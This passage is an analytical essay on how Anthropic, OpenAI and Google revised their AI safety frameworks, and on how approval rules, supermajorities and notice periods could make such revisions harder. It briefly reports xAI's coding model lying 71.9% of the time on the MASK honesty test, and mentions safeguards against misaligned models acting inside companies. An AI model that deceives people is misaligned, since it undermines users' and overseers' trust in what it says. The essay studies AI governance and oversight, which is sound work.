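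Other changes are easier to judge. All three changes in version 3.2, which gave the trust its powers over outside review, tighten the policy. Version 3.4 also tightens it by requiring Anthropic to disclose, at a high level, each redaction in a public risk report. But it loosened two other rules, limiting the fully unredacted reports to a smaller group of staff and allowing a report to describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days earlier. Anthropic wanted the extra time to avoid having to add very recent developments at short notice.

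Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to comment on each risk report, while version 3.1 only requires Anthropic to solicit comprehensive internal feedback. The changelog mentions a change in how the company uses internal feedback, but the website summary describes only two clarifications, so this small change is easy to overlook.

### OpenAI

OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, the day before it released its o3 and o4-mini models. The two versions measured different things, so the change was less straightforward than the loosening from "medium" to "high" risk that Fortune's account suggests. The old limit applied to a model's score after OpenAI had added safeguards, which the company obtained by repeating its capability tests on the safeguarded model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) calls this approach "flawed". Under the new version,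 OpenAI classifies models by what they can do without safeguards and then judges whether the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. A model rated High under the new system might have scored medium under the old one. OpenAI replaced a fixed limit with a judgment about whether the safeguards are good enough.

The clearest loosening was OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion, its models' ability to change people's minds. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" in that category. The next level up would have exceeded the old limit. OpenAI reasoned that the framework is for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion doesn't fit its criteria. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the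 company would instead handle persuasion through its usage rules and its investigations of misuse.

Of the twelve entries in OpenAI's change log, two loosen the framework. One gives less priority to safety drills, and the other, which OpenAI lists as a clarification, is the waiver for when a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Two entries tighten the framework, by specifying safeguards for each risk and by requiring a written report on whether they work. Two others do both. For example, OpenAI began tracking AI self-improvement as a separate category but moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. The remaining six clarify the text or are hard to classify.

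*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review, found the new version better organized and much improved on the risk that a misaligned model might do harm inside the company. But the reviewer thought the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

The framework names nobody who approved the change. It does give reasons, and OpenAI published them with the new text.

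The August 2026 rewrite began differently. Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (2026) that OpenAI had disclosed the work while it was under way, so the public had some warning, though not of the new wording. Anyone who wants to code the changes will need to keep a copy of the April 2025 text for comparison.

### Google

Google's best-known loosening was to its AI Principles, not its safety framework. The original principles, published in 2018, listed applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed the list on February 4, 2025. In the new principles, it promises human oversight and due diligence in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, which leaves it free to decide case by case.

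Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change in a blog post the same day. They cited global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead its development, and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together. They did not say in the post who had approved the change, and Google gave no public notice of it.

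Google made new Gemini 2.0 models widely available the day after it dropped the pledge. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, because the pledge restricted what Google would build for its customers, not which models it could release. On the day it dropped the pledge, Google also published a new version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Someone who followed only that document would have seen new detail on security and deceptive models, and nothing about weapons.

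### The tally

The counts in the table include both the changelog entries and the unlisted changes described above. Version 3.0 has no itemized changelog, so its count includes only the main changes.

| Revision | Loosened | Tightened | Mixed, clarified or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 (October 2024) | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Anthropic 2.1 (March 2025) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic 2.2 (May 2025) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
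| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026) | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Anthropic 3.1 (April 2026) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Anthropic 3.2 (April 2026) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic 3.3 (May 2026) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Google (February 2025) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's total is 20 loosened, 14 tightened and 11 in the last column. Another reader would get somewhat different numbers, and the count gives the pause promise the same weight as the wording on internal reviewers. Anthropic also looks worse here partly because it keeps better records, with nine published versions and a changelog, so there are more changes to find.

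A more reliable finding is that seven of Anthropic's eight revisions loosened something. Its rules always required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust, and there is no sign that the company ever skipped this step. The insider exclusion, the end of the pause promise and the smaller circulation of unredacted reports all appear to have followed this procedure. There is also no public sign that OpenAI broke any rule when it changed its framework, or that Google did when it changed its principles.

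### Changes that leave the text alone

Some of the most disputed episodes don't appear in the tally, because they were reinterpretations. Gallagher describes three.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cyberattacks. Its safety report acknowledged that the protections against misalignment might not appear to meet the standard in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear, and the framework's text mostly supports them. The column listing what OpenAI must do requires these protections for any large-scale internal use of a High cyber model. Autonomy is mentioned only in the neighbouring column, which explains the risk.

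The same month, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google at first replied that its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, and then that it had carried out additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate documentation, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model.

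In the third case, xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

A reader can catch cases like these only by comparing each major release with the framework in force that day, even if the company hasn't amended it.

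## Choosing who must approve a change and by what majority

Anthropic's policy has always required board approval for changes, yet seven of its eight revisions loosened something. How much protection an approval rule provides depends on who the approvers are, whether they can refuse, and how many have to agree.

### Possible approvers

Management knows the most about the models and can correct a mistake quickly. But it also runs the launch that a red line would delay, and it will usually have proposed the change, so its approval adds very little protection.

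A company's directors are less involved in a launch than its executives are, and they can dismiss the chief executive. But executives often sit on the board, and the other directors mostly hear about a proposed change from the people proposing it. A board committee can have time and technical knowledge that the full board lacks. The board can ignore a committee that only gives advice, but if the committee has to approve changes, two or three directors can stop one that most of their colleagues want, so it matters a great deal who appoints them.

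The members of an independent trust own no shares in the company and lose no money when a launch is delayed. They may still believe that the company has to stay ahead of less careful rivals, and that belief can be as strong a reason to loosen a red line as owning shares.

An outside body, such as a nonprofit evaluator or a panel of academics, is the most likely to disagree with the company but also the hardest to recruit. Few companies want to give outsiders a veto over their plans and the confidential material needed to use it well, and an evaluator may not want to share the blame for a release. A body that relies on the company for fees or access also has a reason to approve the changes the company wants.

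### From consultation to veto

A small change in wording can give the trustees a veto. "The board may amend this policy after consulting the trust" only entitles them to be heard, so the policy would instead need a clause such as "No amendment takes effect until the trust approves it in writing." Even a formal veto can fail in several ways.

A rule that counts silence as approval can let a change through without a vote. If the trustees have thirty days to object, a proposal that arrives in August may pass because nobody called a meeting.

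A veto can also fail when there is a second route to the same result. In the 1980s, a right-wing majority in parliament hostile to France's President Mitterrand tried to make policy through government ordinances, which needed his signature. He refused to sign, so the majority passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. A company could similarly move a safeguard out of the policy that its trustees control and into a document that they don't.

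A veto is also weak if the rules for choosing and removing trustees let management replace the people who hold it.

Even people with a secure veto may not use it. In *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?*, König and Junge note that European Union member states usually support proposals they seem to have good reason to block. The study examined 48 proposals to see whether governments had opportunities to trade votes, giving way on one subject to gain on another. A trust that deals with management on budgets, appointments and briefings has similar opportunities.

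### When another approver adds nothing

The French example comes from *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000), which defines veto players as people or bodies "whose agreement is required for the change of the status quo". A body that only has a right to be consulted is not a veto player. Adding a veto player can never make change easier, but often doesn't make it harder either, depending on what the new player wants compared with the others.

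Suppose a framework requires twelve weeks of outside testing before a release. Management would prefer two weeks, and the board would prefer six. Each will accept any proposal closer to its preference than twelve weeks is, so the board will accept anything between zero and twelve weeks. Management can therefore propose two weeks and get exactly what it wants.

The company now gives a veto to a safety committee whose members think four weeks would be right. The new veto has no effect, because the committee will accept everything the board accepts. Tsebelis calls a veto player like this "absorbed", since its position lies between those of the existing players. Adding ten more committees with views in the same range would have no effect either.

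A trust that favors ten weeks makes a large difference because it will refuse anything below eight, so management's best option is to propose just over eight weeks. A trust that favors twelve weeks or more would refuse every reduction.

The right to propose changes matters too. If the trust could put forward a take-it-or-leave-it amendment, it would propose ten weeks, and the board and management would both prefer that to twelve. In this example, control of the agenda makes a difference of nearly two weeks of testing. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have that control.

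How closely a real approver agrees with the board varies by issue. A committee might agree with the board about testing but disagree sharply about security, so its veto would matter for some amendments and not for others. A company can roughly estimate a veto's effect in advance by showing the proposed approver the changelog and asking which past loosenings it would have refused. If it would have refused none, the veto would probably have changed very little. The way a company picks its approvers also affects how much they differ. Anthropic's trust elects most of the directors, so the two bodies may come to think alike, and a trust veto would then add less than the trust's independence suggests.

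### How many votes

A company can also make its red lines harder to change by requiring a supermajority, meaning a voting threshold above one half.

Suppose each director on a board of seven votes for a justified loosening with probability 0.8 and for an unjustified one with probability 0.5, so the directors can tell the two apart somewhat, but far from reliably. If they decide independently, the chance of exactly *j* yes votes is C(7, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(7 − *j*), where *p* is the chance that one director votes yes and C(7, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* directors out of seven. The chance that a proposal passes a five-vote rule is the sum of the chances of five, six and seven yes votes.

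The table shows how often each kind of loosening passes, with the justified kind first. In the middle column, three directors always vote together and the other four decide independently. In the last column, all seven vote the same way.

| Votes needed | All independent | Three vote together | All vote alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 97% / 50% | 88% / 50% | 80% / 50% |
| 5 of 7 | 85% / 23% | 78% / 34% | 80% / 50% |
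| 6 of 7 | 58% / 6% | 66% / 16% | 80% / 50% |

With independent directors, requiring five votes instead of four is a good tradeoff, because it blocks an extra 27 of every 100 unjustified loosenings and only 11 of every 100 justified ones. Requiring a sixth vote blocks 16 more of the unjustified ones but 28 more of the justified. If the two kinds of proposal are equally common, the sixth vote is worthwhile only if a bad loosening does at least about 1.7 times as much harm as the loss of a good one. That could easily be true of a red line on biological weapons, but it is much less likely for the interval between rounds of tests. Unanimity would let through only 21% of justified changes.

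If all seven directors follow the chief executive's lead, a proposal gets either seven yes votes or none, so the threshold has no effect. The middle column is probably closer to a real board. Three directors voting together are enough to raise the pass rate for unjustified changes under the six-vote rule from 6% to 16%. Tsebelis similarly concludes that a supermajority rule restricts change less in a legislature when the members' views are close together.

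A supermajority rule works only if directors judge each change independently. The company could give them a technical adviser who doesn't report to management, or have them write down their views before they meet. Directors also need to be able to tell unjustified loosenings from justified ones. If each director voted for both kinds 80% of the time, a six-vote rule would reduce the share that passes to 58% for both, and the company would get fewer amendments without getting better ones.

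Requiring a second body's approval may do more than raising the board's voting threshold. Suppose a change needs the votes of four of the seven directors and three of five trustees, and the trustees judge changes as well and as independently as the directors. A justified loosening of a red line would pass 91% of the time and an unjustified one 25% of the time. Requiring five directors' votes without trustee approval would block slightly more unjustified changes, but it would also block more justified ones. Requiring five directors and three trustees would give pass rates of 80% and 11%. These figures depend on the trustees' independence, and if they always voted as the board did, their approval would add no protection.

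The rule must also specify whether the required majority is of all members or only of those present. Tsebelis gives the example of the European Parliament, where some amendments need a majority of all members. If a quarter of the members are absent, two thirds of those present have to agree, and if half are absent, the vote must be unanimous. The parliament's leaders responded by concentrating votes on Wednesdays. On a seven-member board, a rule requiring five votes requires unanimity when two directors are absent. Requiring two thirds of the directors present has the opposite problem, because if the quorum is four, three people can loosen a red line.

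### What constitutions show about hard amendment rules

National constitutions provide the largest body of evidence on whether such rules work. *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (Lutz, 1994) studied every amendment in the 50 American states since 1776 and compared the results with 32 national constitutions. Lutz's index of amendment difficulty scores each constitution's procedure, mainly by the majorities it requires, and he found that constitutions with harder procedures had fewer amendments. Pew Research Center's *Hardest and easiest national constitutions to amend* applies his scoring to 106 democracies. Micronesia's constitution is the hardest to amend, at 6.00, followed by that of the United States at 5.10. Germany's scores 1.60, and Slovakia's and Malta's are the easiest at 0.65.

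In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton compared 790 past and present constitutions and found that formal amendment rules had no statistically significant effect on how often countries amended their constitutions. A better predictor was amendment culture, their term for shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable. They had no direct measure of those attitudes, so they used the rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution.

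That measure has drawn a lot of criticism. Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, objects that a country's past amendment rate picks up the effects of anything that persists over time, which makes other causes look weaker than they are. The amendment rule itself may be one of those causes, since countries often keep the same rule when they replace a constitution. The measure can also give odd results. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes that for the United States it is based on the Articles of Confederation, which Americans never amended.

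Tsebelis built a different index of how hard a constitution is to amend, which adds up the share of votes needed in each elected body. A simple majority in one chamber counts as 0.5, and a referendum adds another 0.5. Greece needs three fifths in one parliament and a simple majority in the next, after an election, so it scores 1.10. He compared 94 democracies, leaving out dictatorships because their rulers often ignore the constitution. Countries that scored one standard deviation higher in difficulty amended their constitutions 0.335 standard deviations less often, on average. This is a modest effect, equivalent to about 11% of the variation between countries.

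He also found that nearly all countries with hard amendment rules rarely amend their constitutions, while countries with easy rules vary widely in how often they do, because being able to change a constitution doesn't make anyone want to. The pattern was clearer for amendments that country experts rated as important than for all amendments together.

Researchers disagree even about which constitutions are hard to amend. Ginsburg and Melton found that most existing indexes of amendment difficulty correlated only weakly with one another. Pew puts Belgium and the Netherlands among the fifteen hardest of its 106 democracies and Austria near the bottom, whereas Tsebelis rates Austria's constitution as rigid and the other two as flexible. Part of the difference may arise because, when a constitution offers several amendment procedures, Pew scores the easiest and Tsebelis scores the one that appears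 first. Tsebelis's theory also treats the distance between the approvers' views as crucial, but his index captures only part of it. The index adds nothing for a second chamber with the same party make-up as the first, but it gives full weight to an elected president whose approval is required, even one who always agrees with parliament.

A later study by Blake, Cozza and colleagues (2023), *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates*, found that stricter amendment rules made amendments less frequent, while political trust and civic activism made them more frequent. India and Spain have similarly flexible rules by Tsebelis's measure, but India amends its constitution more than ten times as often. Blake and colleagues suggest that one reason may be Indians' greater trust in their government, courts and parties.

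#### Flexibility and survival

Making a constitution hard to amend may not make it last longer. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) traced 792 constitutional systems in independent states since 1789. Countries had replaced 518 and suspended another 82, leaving 192 in force. They estimate that more than half of constitutions last less than 20 years.

They explain this by looking at the choices of a leader who wants to do something the constitution forbids. The leader can obey, amend the text, get a favorable interpretation, or replace the constitution. When amendment is easy, a determined leader is more likely to amend the constitution than to replace it. Easy amendment may also tempt leaders who would otherwise have obeyed, but amending a constitution usually preserves more of it than replacing it does. When Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92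 features, amended constitutions correlated with their earlier versions at 0.98, and replacements with their predecessors at only 0.53.

Norway is the usual example of flexibility helping a constitution last. *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (The Local, 2014) reports that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years, and that Ginsburg and Melton think Norway's survived for 200 largely because it was easy to change.

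Constitutions may also be too flexible. Elkins and colleagues later found that the most flexible constitutions faced a higher risk of replacement. Tsebelis doubts this result, partly because they measured flexibility by how often countries made amendments and partly because they included dictatorships. In his own data, six of the nine constitutions over a hundred years old are flexible and three are rigid. That fits the argument for flexibility, but nine cases are too few to settle it, and he has no data on constitutions that didn't survive.

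### How far this applies to companies

These studies are about states, which differ from companies in important ways. Tsebelis could leave out countries that ignore their own rules, but anyone writing a safety framework has to ask whether the company will follow it. Constitutions also divide power between rival parties that compete in elections, whereas directors have usually joined the same company because they believe in its plans, so a second approver is more likely to accept any change the first accepts.

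The average democracy in Tsebelis's data amends its constitution in about one year out of four, while Anthropic revised its policy eight times in 21 months. So a rule that could work for a country for a decade might become unworkable for an AI developer within a few months.

Replacing a constitution usually means political upheaval, but a developer can withdraw a voluntary policy with a blog post. This makes the warning from Elkins and colleagues more serious for companies, since management may abandon a framework it cannot amend. Or it could do what South Korea has done several times and write what is really a new document while calling it an amendment, which is close to what Anthropic did with version 3.0.

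The biggest gap in these studies is that they count amendments without judging whether the amendments were good. They give some reason to expect that a stricter approval rule would lead to fewer changes to a company's framework, especially large changes, but they don't show that the changes it prevented would be the bad ones. For assurance on that point, a company has to rely on arguments like the voting example, and on approvers who can tell good changes from bad ones. The research on culture also suggests that a formal rule will have less effect in a company where everyone regards loosening the framework as routine.

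### Different majorities for different changes

A company can set different rules for different parts of its framework, just as many constitutions make some articles harder to amend than others. Countries also differ in how hard they make it to change the same thing. Tsebelis notes that Slovenia requires a two-thirds majority to change its electoral system, while France can change its own through ordinary legislation. French governments switched to proportional representation in 1985 and back again in 1986.

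The aim in a safety framework would be to make the core limits hard to change while letting staff correct technical details quickly. Article XIV of a draft international AI treaty takes this approach. The treaty body's technical staff can change specific definitions and methods of implementation if a majority of its Executive Council agrees. Changing an article's purpose or the voting procedures requires a formal amendment. A third of the member states must support considering the amendment, and then every state must accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a state rejects it within 90 days.

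The 90-day route treats silence as consent, which would be a weakness in a trust's veto but may be necessary for a treaty. If twenty states each had a 0.8 probability of backing a justified amendment and decided independently, all twenty would vote for it only about 1% of the time. Even under the 90-day route, one state can block any amendment, including one that makes the treaty stricter.

Such a demanding top tier gives everyone a reason to seek changes through the lower one. Changing a definition is a promising way to do this, because definitions often contain the real limit. Suppose a red line forbids the release of any model that passes a bioweapons test, and a definition elsewhere sets the pass mark at 50%. Raising the mark to 90% would severely weaken the red line without changing its wording. The draft treaty reserves "fundamental revisions" of an article's purpose for the higher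 tier, but its revision article doesn't name anyone to decide which revisions are fundamental.

A company can reduce this problem by sorting changes according to their effects instead of their place in the document. For a seven-member board and a five-member trust, the tiers might look like this:

| What would change | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Test methods and wording, if every current and planned model would still face the same requirements | The officer in charge of the framework, who reports the change to the board |
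| Thresholds, definitions and required safeguards | Five of the seven directors |
| The red lines, any definition that would let a model past one, and the tiers themselves | Five directors and three of the five trustees |

Under these rules, the new pass mark would need top-tier approval because it would exempt some models from the red line. Corrections to a faulty test could still be approved in a day if they didn't change any model's obligations.

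Someone still has to decide which tier a change belongs in, and the officer who wants quick approval has a reason to choose the lowest. One remedy is to send the officer's list of minor changes to the directors and trustees and let any two of them move an item to a higher tier. Two people could then force a vote on a change but couldn't block it alone.

Anthropic keeps some rules in its policy and others in documents that are easier to change. This works a little like a tiered system, but no rule specifically requires changes that would weaken a core limit to go to the board.

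## Setting notice periods and outside review before a change

A notice period requires a company to disclose a change to its safety framework and wait a set time before putting it into effect. During the wait, the directors can hear from people other than the managers who want the change.

Anthropic's May 2025 amendment shows how much a notice period can matter. The company narrowed its security standard on May 14 and released Claude Opus 4, the first model under that standard, on May 22. If its policy had required 30 days' public notice, a change announced on May 14 could not have taken effect until June 13. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard at launch, delay the launch by 22 days, or announce the change by April 22. Announcing it in April would have been easy and would have given outside security researchers a month to object.

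A notice period also separates the decision to change a rule from the decision to release a model. A company that can amend its framework immediately can make both decisions at the same meeting. If the notice period is longer than the final preparations for a release, the company has to release the model under the old rule or delay it. The directors then have to consider the new rule as one that will govern many models.

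### Waiting for an election, and waiting for comments

Some constitutions require an election before an amendment can pass. Sweden's parliament must pass the same text twice with a general election in between, and the proposal must normally reach the chamber at least nine months before that election. Norway's process is slower. Under Article 121 of its constitution, members submit a proposal in one of the first three annual sessions after an election, and the next parliament votes on it in one of its first three sessions. With four-year terms, the wait is between about one year and nearly seven.

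Holding an election between two votes lets voters replace the people who will cast the second one. A company can also require two votes, but shareholders usually re-elect the same directors, so the same people would usually vote both times. A second vote by the same board 60 days later helps only if the directors learn something in between.

Two details of these rules are easier for companies to copy. Sweden's second vote must be on identical text, so nobody can put a mild draft out for discussion and then adopt a drastic one. A Norwegian proposal lapses if the next parliament doesn't vote on it in time. Without a similar limit, a company could announce that it plans to loosen a red line, let the notice period run out, and then wait to make the change until it wanted to launch something the old rule would have blocked.

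American regulators work on a shorter timescale. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency that wants to change a binding rule generally has to publish the proposal, take comments, and explain the basis and purpose of the final version. This is called notice and comment. The Act sets no minimum comment period, but a 1993 executive order told agencies to allow at least 60 days in most cases. The final rule then usually has to wait another 30 days before taking effect. An ordinary rule change therefore takes roughly 90 days at minimum, and often far longer because the agency has to read the comments. If an agency ignores a serious objection, a court can strike the rule down.

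Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal legislation, that open consultation prevents regulatory capture, in which a regulator starts to serve the companies it regulates. A company revising its own rules has that conflict of interest from the start, so it needs outside comment at least as much.

A safety framework that borrows the Act's 30-day wait should leave out the Act's exemption for rules that relieve a restriction. The exemption makes sense when the wait is meant to give businesses time to comply, but in a safety framework, relieving a restriction is the kind of change that most needs a wait.

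### What the law requires in December 2026

None of the three main sets of rules on frameworks (California's, New York's and the European Union's) requires a developer to disclose a change before it takes effect.

#### California

California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). A large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must "clearly and conspicuously publish" the new version and its reasons for the change "within 30 days" (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). DLA Piper (2025) points out that the statute doesn't say what makes a modification material, so the developer makes the first judgment about whether a change counts.

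A developer could therefore loosen a safeguard on March 1, release a model on March 2 and publish the new rule on March 31. SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, summarizing the steps they took to fulfill their framework. Readers would get that report four weeks before they could see the new rule. OpenAI has promised to publish material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days, which is no sooner than the law already requires.

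Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of any such company's annual revenue.

The law could still help a company that wants to bind itself. A framework under SB 53 has to describe how the developer will update it, and METR's *Frontier AI regulations*, a guide to these laws, describes a framework's commitments as legally binding. A developer whose framework promised 60 days' notice of changes would risk a penalty if it skipped the notice. The promise would have to cover changes to the notice rule itself, or the company could delete that rule without notice. The promise would also have to be in the document the company uses to comply with the law, which at Anthropic is not the Responsible Scaling Policy.

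SB 53 does little to protect staff who object to a lawful amendment. Its whistleblower protections cover employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is violating the Act or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. An engineer who merely thinks the board is about to make a mistake probably doesn't qualify. Anthropic's internal channels have a similar gap. In February 2026, the company added ways for staff to report violations of its policy or ask about them informally, but an amendment the board has properly approved isn't a violation.

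#### New York

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Its rule on framework changes, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), uses almost the same wording as California's and requires developers to publish the changed framework and a justification "within thirty days".

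New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for each later one, but private citizens cannot sue under the Act, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that earlier versions had fines starting at $10 million and $30 million.

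New York, unlike California, gives a state office power to write further rules. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), the office may consider new reporting duties, including "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office". The office could perhaps use this power to require drafts, though a developer would argue that the Act already gives developers thirty days after a change. Davis Polk notes that such rules must go through notice and comment, so the public will get advance warning of new reporting rules. The public may still get no advance warning when a developer changes a red line.

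#### The European Union

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out rules on safety frameworks that cover "any update", not only material ones. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated". The signatory must then give the Commission's AI Office unredacted access "within five business days" of the update being "confirmed".

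That is much faster than 30 days, but only the regulator gets the full text, and the public may see no more than a summary. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, provides for publishing summaries "as necessary".

The Code leaves each signatory to describe how it will decide when an update is confirmed. A company could therefore give advance notice by treating the board's vote as confirmation and putting the change into effect 60 days later. The AI Office would then have the text for about seven weeks before the change applied. The Code requires a developer to confirm its first framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, but its measures on updates don't require any lead time.

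The Code also limits changes by requiring an updated framework to be "at least state-of-the-art", so a signatory that loosened its framework too far could fall out of compliance with the Code. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, examine models and require corrective measures under the AI Act, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24. By late November, the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Of the three authorities, the AI Office is the best placed to respond to a weakened framework, but a developer may have released a model under that framework before the office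 responds.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | July 2025 text; AI Act enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |
| Changes it covers | Material ones | Material ones | All |
| Who gets the new text | The public | The public | The AI Office |
| Deadline | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | Five business days after confirmation |
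| Duty to give notice before the change takes effect | None | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

#### Federal pre-emption

Federal law could displace the two state laws. SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". In December 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which Davis Polk describes as a set of directives aimed at "the most onerous and excessive" state AI laws, including possible lawsuits against states. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress can override one, but appears not to have done so by December 2026.

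OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress copy the main state requirements into federal law and then pre-empt the states. Khan warns that if pre-emption comes before the government has working evaluation methods, the state laws will be gone and the federal system won't work yet. She thinks Congress could set up transparency rules fastest, because templates already exist. Advance notice would be easy to add to a federal law, because changing "within 30 days" to "at least 30 days before" wouldn't require new evaluation methods.

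### What outside reviewers can do now

Developers have recently given outsiders far more access than these laws require. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to get employee-like access. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. They have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

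In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which test or study AI models. Each agrees the scope of its work with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

For amendments, what matters is whether these reviewers see a draft, can publish their views on it, and can hold it up.

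| | Sees a draft amendment? | Can publish on it? | Can delay it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports | Not part of the role | Their published comments concern the reports | No |
| METR's staff inside Anthropic | Possibly, through their access, but the announced role doesn't guarantee it | Probably, subject to redactions | No announced power |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Only if it falls within the agreed scope | Within that scope, subject to redactions and requests for delay | No announced power |

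Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the role of embedded evaluators is to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents and help assess whether models and training processes are aligned. Verifying adherence means checking the company's conduct against its current rules. If METR found that Anthropic was breaking a rule and the board then deleted that rule, METR would from then on be checking against the weaker text. Khan makes the same criticism of the annual audits OpenAI proposes, which would test compliance with a framework the developer writes.

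Embedded evaluators would be good reviewers of amendments because they can see what a change would do in practice. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. An outsider reading a proposal to relax monitoring would struggle to tell whether the monitoring had ever caught anything, while someone working inside the company could find out. A developer could add a sentence to the evaluators' agreement entitling them to receive every draft amendment on the day it goes to the board.

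### Choosing the terms

#### How long

Thirty days is enough for an outsider to read a marked-up draft and write to the board, but a formal review needs longer. A 60-day schedule could give the reviewer 30 days to report, management 15 days to answer, and the directors 15 days to read the report and the answer before voting. The reviewer's 30 days is realistic because Anthropic already asks reviewers of its risk reports to publish their comments within that time.

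Applying the wait to every change would cause a backlog. Versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of Anthropic's policy came 27 days apart, so a 60-day wait would have left all three pending at the end of May 2026. Version 3.2 only tightened the policy, so there was no reason to delay it. If the wait had applied only to changes that loosen the policy, version 3.2 could have taken effect immediately.

A company can also tie the wait to models instead of the calendar. Under the US Constitution's Twenty-seventh Amendment, a change in the pay of members of Congress cannot take effect until after the next House election. Similarly, a framework could exempt any model already in testing on the day of the notice from a loosened rule, so that the old rule still applies to it. Managers then couldn't loosen a rule for an upcoming launch, however early they saw the problem coming. The drawback is that companies often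 discover a test is faulty by running it, and they would have to keep applying that test to the model that exposed the fault. A fixed period of 60 days is probably the better default unless the framework has a separate procedure for urgent corrections.

#### What to disclose

The notice should include the old and new wording, the reasons for the change, and a list of the current and planned models whose requirements would change. Companies will be most reluctant to disclose the list, but it is the best evidence of whether the change is a general improvement or is meant to ease one model's launch. If the names are confidential, the company can give them to the reviewer and directors and publish only the number of models.

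#### Who picks and pays the reviewer

Anthropic's policy already requires the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the company's choice of reviewers for risk reports. The company could extend this requirement to reviewers of amendments by adding only a few words to the policy.

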